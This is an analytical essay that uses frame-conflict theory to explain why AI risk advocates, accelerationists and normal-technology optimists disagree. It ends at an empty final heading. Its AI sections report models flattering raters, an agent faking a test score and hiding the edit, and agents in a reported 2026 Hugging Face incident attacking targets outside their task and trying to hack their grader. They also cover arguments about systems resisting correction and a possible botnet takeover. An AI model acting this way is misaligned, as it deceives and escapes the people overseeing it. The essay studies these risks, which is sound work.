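# Why AI risk advocates and AI optimists talk past each other: an analysis by frame conflict

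## What is a frame conflict?

The public debate over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has two camps that watch the same events and draw opposite lessons from them. Risk advocates hold that advanced AI poses a serious chance of existential catastrophe, and that governments should build policy around that chance. AI optimists hold that AI should advance quickly or without special restraint, because its benefits are vast or its risks ordinary. When a laboratory releases a system that can do a programmer's day of work unaided, risk advocates take the release as a warning and AI optimists take it as a promise, even if they agree on every detail of what the system did. (Existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Studies draw its boundary in different places, so an estimate of its probability means little without the definition attached.)

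Frame conflict is a concept from policy studies that may explain this pattern. Donald Schön and Martin Rein developed it to account for public disputes that persist despite research on them. Their 1994 book *Frame Reflection* examined disputes over abortion, welfare, persistent poverty and environmental destruction. Schön and Rein argued that people see a policy situation through a frame, a structure of belief, perception and value that shapes what they see as the problem, which facts they think matter and what they think should be done. In a frame conflict, the sides hold incompatible frames, so facts that both accept do not settle the dispute.

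### How a frame works

Schön and Rein's 1994 book, as quoted in Braun's *Between representation and narration*, describes frames as "underlying structures of belief, perception, and appreciation". "Appreciation" here means judging what is good or bad about a situation. Any policy situation has far more features than a person can attend to, and a frame lets them pick out a few and ignore the rest.

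Naming means singling out certain features of a situation as relevant, and framing means arranging those features into an account that makes sense and points to a course of action. Scholten and van Nispen, in *Building Bridges Across Frames*, add that frames are usually tacit. People rarely notice that they have named anything, and believe they are just describing the situation.

Slum housing is the example Schön used most. Suppose two planners look at a street of old tenements with crowded flats and low rents, where families have lived near one another for decades. One sees blight, pointing to the damp, the crowding and the fire risk, and reads the low rents as a sign of decay. This planner thinks of blight as a disease that will spread to the next street unless it is removed, and so recommends demolition. The other planner sees a natural community, with relatives on the same staircase and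 neighbours who mind each other's children, and reads the low rents as the reason these families have been able to stay. This planner recommends repairing the buildings and leaving the people where they are.

Both planners could agree on the facts in a survey of the street, such as the number of people per room and the state of the roofs. A more exact survey would not bring them closer, because each would interpret the results through the frame they already have.

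Schön called the step from description to recommendation the "normative leap". *Using Disagreements for Superordinate Frame Configuration* (Laetus in Praesens, 1993) summarises a 1987 talk at Strathclyde University in which he described a frame as "a way of getting from data to recommendations, from facts to values". No recommendation follows from the statement that a street is crowded unless someone adds a judgement about what is worth having. The word "blight" implies this judgement without stating it, since nobody needs an argument that disease is bad and should be cured. The leap is therefore hard for the planner making it to notice, because demolition seems like part of the observation.

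People often frame a situation through metaphor. In *Generative metaphor*, first published in 1979, Schön (1993) defined the term as the "carrying over" of a frame from one domain of experience to another. In one of his examples, a product research team could not get a brush with synthetic bristles to spread paint smoothly until someone remarked that a paintbrush is a kind of pump. The team then began to look at how the bristles bend and at the spaces between them, through which the brush forces the paint. They had overlooked both despite looking at brushes for a long time. Metaphors that only decorate an existing view do not change what people notice in this way.

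The metaphor helped in the paintbrush case, and the team could test it by painting a wall. Metaphors in social policy are rarely so easy to test. UIA's *Generative metaphor and policy-making* quotes Schön's larger claim that the difficulties of social policy have "more to do with problem setting than with problem solving". People focus on choosing the best means to an end, when the trouble lies in how they chose the end. When both the fault and its remedy seem obvious, Schön takes this as the mark of a generative metaphor at work.

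He thought people could not stop thinking in metaphors, but he wanted them to spell the metaphor out and look for the places where it fails. A planner who had followed the disease metaphor far enough, for instance, might have noticed that a patient who recovers from surgery goes on living in the same body, while the tenants of a demolished street have to live somewhere else.

### Disagreements and controversies

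Schön and Rein distinguish policy disagreements from policy controversies. In a disagreement, the parties share a frame, and evidence can settle the dispute. Two planners who both see blight may dispute whether demolition costs less than repair, and a competent estimate will end the argument. *Frame-reflective policy discourse* (Rein and Schön, 1991) describes intractable controversies as "relatively immune to resolution by reference to evidence". Elections, power grabs or bargains may settle them for a while. Some fade when circumstances change and return later in a new form.

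They add that people in a controversy also "disagree about the nature of their disagreements". One side may think the dispute is about a factual error the other keeps making, while the other thinks it is about whose interests count. Each then proposes a remedy for a dispute the other does not think they are having. Laetus in Praesens reports that Schön called the usual explanations for such deadlocks (emotion, values and politics) "junk categories", because people can use them to explain away whatever they do not understand without questioning their own approach. His criticism applies to any debate in which the two sides attribute each other's views to fear or money.

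Schön's statements vary on how strongly frame conflicts resist being settled by facts. In the 1979 paper, according to UIA's account, he held that no appeal to the facts can resolve a frame conflict, because people have already selected and filtered the relevant facts through their metaphors. The 1991 chapter describes such disputes as only "relatively immune" to resolution by facts. On the strong version, no observation could count against a frame, and it would be hard to explain why people ever change their minds about housing or anything else. The weaker version is more believable, and it leaves room for evidence to move some people on some points, slowly. It also makes frame conflict a matter of degree, so a dispute can involve a large amount of it and still contain ordinary questions that research could answer.

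A Dutch case illustrates this resistance. In the early 2000s the Dutch parliament set up a committee, led by the politician Stef Blok, to find out why the country's policy on integrating immigrants had failed. The committee commissioned a review of existing research, held hearings and concluded that integration had been a total or partial success, chiefly because immigrants had made progress in education and work. Leading politicians rejected this conclusion. They objected less to the figures than to the committee's focus on schooling and jobs, because they thought the trouble lay in culture and religion. Scholten and van Nispen interpret the episode as a frame conflict because the committee measured success by a socio-economic idea of integration that no longer dominated Dutch politics.

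This reading is persuasive, but others are possible. Critics also accused the research institute of a conflict of interest, alleging that its experts had helped make the policy they were now judging. Distrust of a source can lead to the same rejection as a difference of frame. Parliament also adopted many of the committee's practical recommendations, so even here the deadlock was only partial.

Schön and Rein also distinguish rhetorical frames, which people use to persuade others in debate, from action frames, which guide what people and institutions do. The two can differ. A mayor may praise a neighbourhood's community spirit in speeches while the city's building department keeps condemning its houses, and someone who knew only the speeches would misjudge the city's policy. Essays, interviews and staged debates are mostly evidence of rhetorical frames. To learn about action frames, researchers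 have to look at budgets, rules and what organisations do when two goals conflict.

Schön and Rein proposed frame reflection as a remedy. In frame reflection, people examine their own frame and their opponent's while working on a practical problem, and are willing to revise their own. Critics question how often anyone manages this.

### Sorting problems by knowledge and values

Only some hard policy problems involve a frame conflict. The Dutch policy scholars Matthijs Hisschemöller and Robert Hoppe sort problems into a grid by whether people agree on the values at stake and whether they are certain of the relevant knowledge.

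| | People are certain of the knowledge | People are uncertain of the knowledge or dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| **People agree on values** | Structured problem: supplying clean water | Moderately structured problem: starting a seaweed industry |
| **People disagree on values** | Moderately structured problem: setting a speed limit | Unstructured problem: climate change |

Hoppe's *The social and political construction of public policy problems* compares a structured problem to a puzzle. The puzzle may be complicated, but its pieces are given and fit together in one way. Governments hand such problems to engineers and administrators, and politics plays little part in solving them.

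People involved in seaweed farming in Sweden shared a goal but lacked knowledge. Potting, Thomas and Gröndahl (2021), in *Stakeholder participation in sustainability assessment of non-wicked problems*, report that when their project began in 2013, almost everyone consulted thought the industry was a good idea, but there was little solid research on how farms would affect the surrounding water or whether they would be profitable. The natural response is more research. With a speed limit, the difficulty can be a disagreement about values instead. Engineers may know fairly well how many deaths each limit would cause, while drivers and pedestrians still disagree about how much delay is worth accepting to save a life. Further studies of road deaths will not settle that disagreement, but a bargain might. Guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, makes a similar distinction,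 advising analysts to highlight weak evidence and ignorance where the difficulty is knowledge, and the influence of values where the difficulty is values.

Unstructured problems combine both difficulties, and intractable controversies tend to arise around them. Potting and colleagues note that writers often treat climate change as the extreme example. Officials dislike unstructured problems because they cannot act on them. Drawing on Hoppe's work, Dijk, de Kraker and colleagues (2017) write in *Sustainability assessment as problem structuring* that policymakers are under pressure to deliver, so they try to turn an unstructured problem into a structured one. They can do this by leaving out whatever does not fit, which is roughly the mistake the Blok committee made, but those who care about the omitted part then reject the result.

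The grid does not quite fit Schön and Rein's account of frames. Its two axes separate knowledge from values, but Rein and Schön deny that one can understand controversies by separating them, because a frame combines facts, values, theories and interests in a single way of seeing. Hoppe concedes that the separation is philosophically suspect, but keeps it because modern institutions rely on it. Governments ask scientists for facts and politicians for value judgements.

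Suppose two groups disagree about both facts and values. The two disagreements may be unrelated, in which case the groups could address them one at a time, using research for the facts and negotiation for the values. Or a single frame on each side may be producing both disagreements, in which case progress on the facts will do little to resolve the dispute, because each side will find new facts to care about. Both situations belong in the same cell of the grid, so telling them apart requires a closer look at how the two groups argue.

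### Other meanings of "framing"

Several fields use the word "frame", and two of their meanings are easy to confuse with Schön and Rein's.

Psychologists use "framing" to mean the effect of wording on choice. In the best-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Some read that one programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most took the certain option. Others read that 400 people would die for certain under one programme, while the other offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Most of them took the gamble. The outcomes are identical in both versions, so an outsider can fairly call the switch inconsistent. "Blight" and "community",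 by contrast, pick out different features of the street rather than describing the same ones in different words, so a person can prefer one to the other without making an error in reasoning.

In media studies, framing usually means a choice that a communicator makes. The political communication scholar Robert Entman defined it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent in a text to promote a particular view of the problem and its solution. Van Hulst, Metze and colleagues (2024), in *Discourse, framing and narrative*, give the example of news about increased oil drilling in the Arctic, which one can present as an environmental problem, an economic opportunity for the region or an answer to the world's demand for energy. A press officer can try all three and keep whichever works best. A frame in Schön and Rein's sense is harder to change, because the person who holds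 it understands the issue through it and may not be aware of it.

The line between the two is not always sharp. People can come to believe their own publicity, and they also use publicity to promote sincere beliefs. Policy scholars use the term "frame" in both senses. *Approaches to policy framing* (Dodge and Metze, 2024) reviewed 68 articles from four policy journals and sorted them into five approaches. Some of these study how people make sense of an issue together, and others study how rivals use frames against each other. The largest group, with 21 articles, uses frames to explain why policy changes or stays the same. *From Policy "Frames" to "Framing"* (van Hulst and Yanow, 2016) argues for studying framing as something people do, because the noun "frame" suggests a fixed object in somebody's head. This variation in usage is behind the complaint that the concept is too vague to test.

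### Three tests for a frame conflict

The concept is more useful if we can say what would count as evidence for or against a disagreement being a frame conflict. Schön and Rein's account suggests three signs of one.

**Shared facts support opposite conclusions.** An observer looks for a statement that both sides would accept, such as the survey of the tenement street, and checks what each infers from it. Opposite conclusions alone are weak evidence of a frame conflict, because people who share a frame can also interpret the same facts differently. Two doctors may disagree about a scan but agree to wait for the biopsy. Often the difference comes from the reference class, the set of past cases someone uses to judge how likely an outcome is in a new case. A planner who compares a proposed demolition with past sanitary reforms will expect healthier tenants, while one who compares it with past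 evictions will expect scattered families. If the two can make progress in discussing which comparison fits better, they probably have a disagreement, but if each finds the other's comparison irrelevant, a frame conflict becomes more likely.

**The sides name different problems, so their conclusions need not contradict each other.** One can check this by writing out each side's main conclusion and considering whether both could be true. A street can be unhealthy to live in and also be a community worth keeping. Immigrants to the Netherlands could have done well at school and at work while conflicts over culture and religion grew worse. When both conclusions could be true, refuting one would not settle the main disagreement, because the sides disagree about which problem deserves attention first. Each side tends to find the other evasive, because the other keeps answering a different question.

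**The sides cannot agree on what evidence would settle the matter.** People who share a frame can usually find a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view on the main issue. For the planners arguing over costs, it is the price of new roofs. Across frames the search tends to fail. *Heuristics for practitioners of policy design* (Hoppe, 2017) observes that people may differ widely in what they deem a relevant fact and what they accept as evidence. Events may not settle the matter either. Bovens and 't Hart, in *Frame multiplicity and policy fiascoes*, found that analysts with different frames explain even failed policies in very different ways, and so blame different people and draw different lessons. This sign is more informative than the other two, and it is simple to check for by asking each side to name in advance a finding that would change its mind, then asking the other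 side whether that finding bears on the question. But someone who would lose money or status by conceding may also decline to name one, so a failure to find a crux is good evidence of a frame conflict only when both sides have honestly tried.

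## How does each side frame AI?

The AI debate has three frames, because the label "AI optimists" covers two that have little in common. Risk advocates see AI as something people may lose control of. Accelerationists, one group of optimists, see it as a source of enormous benefits that people would miss if AI were delayed. The other optimists see it as a normal technology, powerful in the way electricity is, that will spread slowly enough for institutions to manage. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson treats "Is artificial intelligence normal?" as the question beneath the whole debate, and risk advocates and accelerationists would both answer no.

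### The risk advocates' argument

The argument is older than the systems it now concerns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has made versions of it for two decades. He and Nate Soares gave it its starkest form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has four steps:

1. AI systems will keep getting more capable, until they surpass people.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intended.
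3. The more capable a system with the wrong goals becomes, the harder it is to correct.
4. The first serious failure may leave nobody able to try again.

The case for rising capability increasingly rests on AI's role in its own development. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds its successor, which then does the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code volume is a rough measure, since a program can get longer without getting better. Anthropic also grants that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. Joe Benton, who left the company's safety team in August 2026, warns in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that achieving it could take progress "from merely fast to uncontrollable".

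Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, explains the second step in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post from September 2026. Developers first train a model to imitate vast amounts of human text. People wrote that text while pursuing their own goals, so the patterns the model learns carry those goals. Developers then train the model by trial and error, adjusting the network so that behaviour they score highly becomes more likely. They reward correct answers to problems, tasks completed with software tools, and responses that human raters approve of.

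Raters' approval is a vague target because people can approve of something for bad reasons. For example, answers that tell people what they want to hear often score better than true ones, so models learn to flatter even though no developer wanted them to. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and had children, but their descendants invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. Bengio uses "goal" to mean only that a system behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded, so the argument does not require the system to be conscious.

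Slightly wrong goals in an AI system matter mostly because its developers may not always be able to fix them. Staying in operation, gathering information and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system may pursue them without being asked. Researchers call these instrumental goals. Suppose a company tells an agent to raise a test score, and the agent finds that editing the recorded score is quicker than doing the work. A weak agent will do this clumsily and its supervisors will notice, but a stronger one, by Bengio's account, is better at finding actions that achieve its goal, which may include hiding the edit.

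*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

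The incident is good evidence that training can produce coordinated behaviour nobody wanted. It is weaker evidence that AI systems will seek power or survival in any lasting way, since attacking a grader is a form of cheating on a test, and agents that sacrifice themselves are not protecting themselves. Bengio presents his explanations of such behaviour as hypotheses.

The last step turns a serious problem into a possible existential catastrophe. Engineers usually make technology safe by learning from failures, as when investigators study plane crashes and manufacturers build better aircraft. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this process fails with a system strong enough to stop people from changing it. Methods tested on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a stronger one, under conditions nobody had been able to test. Amodei expects the damage to grow with capability, which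 would allow for smaller disasters before a final one, but Yudkowsky and Soares have little faith in such warnings.

The four steps form a chain, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a risk of about 6%, while someone who gives each step 80% gets about 41%. Estimates from prominent risk advocates vary at least this much. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists several. Geoffrey Hinton, another of the 2018 Turing laureates, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI to found a research nonprofit, has given even odds of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. His group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes a race to automate AI research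 that ends, in one version, with human extinction.

These people share a frame even though their risk estimates vary widely, because even the lowest would be an outrageous risk for a company to impose on everyone else. Bengio states this value judgement in an October 2026 letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, writing that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Few people could follow that rule literally, since almost every large undertaking carries some remote chance of disaster. It is easier to apply as a rule about who has to prove safety. Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that before developers train or release a system, they should have to prove to independent experts that doing so is safe. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* also calls for licences and compulsory liability insurance,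 as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.

In the same speech he compares humanity's situation to a car speeding into dense fog, with his children and grandson beside him. The image makes slowing down seem the obvious choice. It leaves out any reason for the journey, such as getting a passenger to a hospital.

Risk advocates' most common historical comparison is the atomic bomb. Bengio wants guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In his letter, he recalls the US offer, presented to the UN by Bernard Baruch in 1946, to place its atomic weapons under international control. Rivalry ended the plan within a year. In October 2026, Bengio and Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator, as Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists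 calling for international AI regulator*. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and want governments to ban the development of superintelligence by treaty.

### Pacing the frontier

Amodei offers a milder remedy. In his September essay, he defines "pacing the frontier" as building AI at a balanced rate, so that companies have time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators have time to confirm that they have. Companies would keep training models, and technical progress would continue.

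Amodei came to support a slowdown because of the Hugging Face incident and because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, chiefly because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. The models of that time could barely deceive anyone and could not act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and Amodei thinks studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

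The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
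- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify the other's compliance.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a sequel published in November, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had published an accord on superintelligence that, by Amodei's account, advocates similar steps across the industry.

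Amodei shares the risk advocates' account of the problem, but he objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI. If so, it matters who leads, and a careful company does some good by competing. He therefore calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. It would forgo great benefits and might let authoritarian states build the technology first.

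Bengio rejects this reasoning. He argues that no company or country is prepared to build advanced AI safely, so having the more conscientious ones get there first cannot help much. Both men think the danger is grave and development should slow, but they disagree about whether companies can be careful enough while competing. Evidence about the companies' conduct could partly answer that question.

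Pacing also appeals to people who do not share the risk frame. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably, though Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up a different reason for pacing: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Someone who wants pacing because it will bring powerful AI sooner can support the same bill as someone who wants it because powerful AI may kill everyone. They would disagree once a safety test called for a delay too long for faster progress later to make up.

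### The acceleration frame

Accelerationists argue from history. Over the past few centuries, new technology has brought longer lives, fewer child deaths and more food. Human intelligence produced that technology, so they expect a cheap and plentiful supply of intelligence to produce much more of it. They see the world without advanced AI as already dangerous, because people die every day of diseases that a later generation will be able to cure. In their view, delaying AI adds to these deaths, even though nobody can name the people who die because of the delay.

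The investor Marc Andreessen made the case most combatively in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He called AI a philosopher's stone, wrote that people would die if it were slowed down, and described deaths that AI could have prevented as a form of murder. The manifesto listed existential risk and the precautionary principle among its enemies. It drew on effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022 and took its name in mockery of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that had supported much of the early work on AI risk. Most effective accelerationists thought that technology was good for people. A few valued the growth of intelligence for its own sake and did not much mind if machines replaced humanity, so their view could not appeal to people who did mind.

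The argument about lives can be put in rough numbers. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths. This is a serious moral claim, and risk advocates who treat delay as harmless have not answered it. Amodei takes this claim seriously, even though he proposes slowing down. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

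The accelerationists' conclusion from this arithmetic depends heavily on a low estimate of the risk. The 6 million lives lost to a year's delay are less than 0.1% of the about 8 billion people alive. If the delay lowered the probability of human extinction by just 0.1 percentage points, it would save more lives in expectation than it lost, even without counting future generations. Accelerationists therefore have to hold that the risk is negligible or that delay would not reduce it. Many take the first view. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, calls the warning that AI could wipe out humanity nonsense, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026).

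Others argue that delay might add to the danger. One argument is that rival states may not slow down. Another is that if the risks of nuclear war and engineered disease grow as technology advances, humanity may need something wiser than itself to survive them. The second argument accepts that the world is fragile, which most accelerationists dislike saying. It succeeds only if some other danger is about as large as the danger from AI and likely to strike during the delay.

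The optimists also frame AI as a question of freedom. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) describes investors with considerable influence in the White House, including Andreessen and David Sacks, its former AI adviser, as fundamentally opposed to regulation. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, argues that safety rules threaten small companies that cannot afford to comply. On this view, the power to decide who may build AI is dangerous, and a licensing system would give that power to officials and a few large firms. The US government no longer fits neatly into this camp, given the accord that Amodei welcomes.

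Accelerationists place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to slow development. They argue that since technology in general has gone well, anyone who says AI is different should have specific evidence. For years risk advocates could offer mainly abstract arguments about minds and goals, which accelerationists could reasonably call speculation. The incidents of 2026 have weakened that reply. The historical record is also less favourable than it first appears, because technology has mostly gone well for those who had it but often badly for people, and nearly always for animals, who faced someone with much more of it. Risk advocates think this is the right comparison for AI.

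### AI as a normal technology

The other group of optimists doubts that AI will either save humanity or conquer it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They object that utopian and dystopian writers both treat AI as "akin to a separate species". They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

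Narayanan and Kapoor expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on people and organisations than on what the best model can do in a laboratory. After researchers discover a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations eventually reorganise to take advantage of them. Factories had electric power for decades before it did much for productivity. Owners had to redesign buildings and workflows laid out around a central steam engine, and a better dynamo would not have sped this up much.

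Some evidence from everyday use fits the view of AI as a normal technology. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, from the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), describes the way people are taking up generative AI as "the most normal way imaginable", and even boring. But the uptake of chatbots is little evidence of whether a later system might act without anyone adopting it first.

Narayanan has become more explicit about the limits of this position as AI has advanced. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), he compared AI's scale to that of the industrial revolution and said that he and Kapoor were not AI sceptics. He defended their framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement arrives. He also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The future people expect affects what they do now.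 Someone who thinks AI will replace human work within a few years might try to get rich before their skills lose value, while someone who thinks it will amplify human work has good reason to acquire more skills.

The latest statement is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), by Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan. It announces a research organisation and describes advanced AI as a transformative technology whose capabilities will keep improving quickly. The three still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of social transformation. They want dramatic institutional change and a broad set of defences against AI's risks. Alignment is only one of these defences, and they regard resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, as the most neglected. "Optimist" is an awkward label for them, and it applies only because they believe society can handle AI's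 risks without treating the technology as a new species.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease rapidly, while others reply that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials, but ask whether regulators could make testing faster, for instance by simulating some of it on computers. Saving the 6 million lives a year that accelerationists cite would then depend at least as much on reforming drug regulation as on building a better model.

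AI optimists agree that capability is rising fast and can accept that training can go wrong, but they dispute the later steps of the risk advocates' four-step argument. They think the harm an AI system can do depends on what surrounds it, including secure software and alert institutions, so a model with bad goals need not lead to an irrecoverable failure.

Risk advocates reasonably reply that the bottlenecks that slow down a hospital or a law firm do not slow down an attacker. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need Hugging Face to adopt them first. Resilience answers this only if defenders can build it as quickly as attackers improve.

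The two groups also draw opposite lessons from the slowness of institutions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. His concern is that they may fail to act before it is too late. Kapoor and colleagues agree that institutions move slowly and need serious reform, but they also regard institutions as an important source of stability during a turbulent period, and they see this slowness as part of the reason AI will not transform society overnight.

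### The three frames compared

The table sets out each frame as its most committed holders would recognise it. Plenty of people combine parts of several.

| | Risk | Acceleration | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Problem named** | People may lose control of systems more capable than themselves | Disease, poverty and stagnation last longer than they need to | Institutions are poorly prepared to use AI well and absorb its shocks |
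| **Reference class** | Nuclear weapons; weaker groups facing stronger ones | Inventions that lengthened and enriched human life | Electricity, the car and the internet |
| **Main metaphor** | A car speeding into fog | A philosopher's stone | A bottleneck |
| **Who bears the burden of proof** | Developers, before they train or deploy a system | Anyone who wants to slow development | Anyone who claims AI will break the pattern of earlier technologies |
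| **Error most feared** | Building a system that nobody can correct | Withholding a technology that would have saved lives | Planning around superintelligence while neglecting resilience and reform |
| **Time horizon** | Months to a few years | About a decade, in which every year counts | Decades |
| **Remedy** | Licensing, international control, and a slowdown or ban | Fast development with few rules | Resilience, institutional reform and regulation of particular uses |

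The entries in each column support one another. For example, people who argue about the burden of proof are often disagreeing about what to compare AI with. Someone who compares it with nuclear weapons will naturally demand proof of safety in advance, since nobody lets a private company test a warhead to learn its effects. Someone who compares it with electricity will find that demand strange, because no inventor in the 1880s could have proved that electric power would be safe in every later use, and societies dealt with its dangers as they appeared, through wiring codes and inspections.

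Kapoor and colleagues instead sort views by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the bottlenecks seriously. They place themselves in the corner of their chart that takes both seriously. Many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics share another corner, because both expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. Their chart shows an agreement that talk of two camps hides. Accelerationists and risk advocates both think AI will soon be powerful enough to remake the world, and they disagree mainly about whether people would survive and benefit.

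### Three readings of one proof

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, had gone unproved for 167 years. Alpöge supplied the initial strategy, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and by his own account Claude far outpaced him near the end. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean verified the result. As recently as July, forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected a proof in the 2040s, and before the announcement they had moved their estimate to around 2035.

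None of the three groups needs to dispute any of this. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said the hypothesis was the mathematical result that people had most clearly named in advance as an early warning of dangerous AI. He expects the methods to work on anything with a definite test of success, including designing better AI. He compared the proof to a company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That is below weapons grade, but the same production line may be able to enrich it further.

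The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had made a related argument two months earlier in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). He recalls that sceptics twenty years ago said they would worry once AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of mathematical challenges. He thinks those signs have now appeared, and he has no patience with people who respond by naming a new one. His criticism is fair to anyone who named these signs and then dropped them. But a proof is evidence about capability, the first of the risk advocates' four steps, and does not show whether a system's goals are sound or whether people could correct it.

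An accelerationist can read the same announcement as the first of the promised benefits. Alpöge wrote that what he had seen was "one dawn across science of something far greater". He was describing his own amazement and did not argue against regulation, but his words capture what accelerationists hope for. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) places the proof within ten days in November that also brought new results in complexity theory and solutions to many problems in combinatorics, some of them from a 16-year-old student working on her laptop. If AI can do for biology what it has done for number theory, then a year of delay looks very harmful.

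On the normal-technology reading, the proof is a triumph in an area where everyone should have expected triumphs. A computer can check a proof line by line, so an AI system can try, fail and try again without waiting for a person or an experiment. Ten days before the announcement, Kapoor and colleagues had written of a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks like this and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. VentureBeat also notes that human researchers still set the agenda and have to make sense of the results.

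The mathematician Lin Lin is harder to assign to either side. Lin (2026), in *Intelligence as Infrastructure*, points out that computers overtook the top chess players in 1997 and the top Go players in 2016, and that most mathematicians felt no need to change careers. Lin nonetheless thinks that, to mathematicians, superintelligence now seems closer than ever, if it has not already arrived, while many experimental scientists feel very differently. The normal-technology account would predict this difference, because experimental scientists have to wait for results from the physical world.

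The readings do converge on one factual question, whether AI research is more like proving theorems or running a hospital. Yudkowsky assumes that much of it has a definite test of success, so a method good enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis should soon speed up AI development. Kapoor and colleagues doubt this and plan to repeat their tests as models improve. Narayanan says his framework holds only if there is no discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, so a clear result should matter to both sides.

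Learning whether recursive self-improvement is near might settle less of the dispute than it seems. The economist Noah Smith complains in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears is about this question, and he has come to doubt that it is the right one to discuss. Narayanan takes recursive self-improvement seriously but says he is not very worried about it. If AI agents began producing excellent research next year, he would have to revise his view of how fast capability can grow, but he could still believe that hospitals, courts and factories will take years to change. A risk advocate would reply that a system with the wrong goals might not need the cooperation of these institutions.

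## What happens when the two sides argue?

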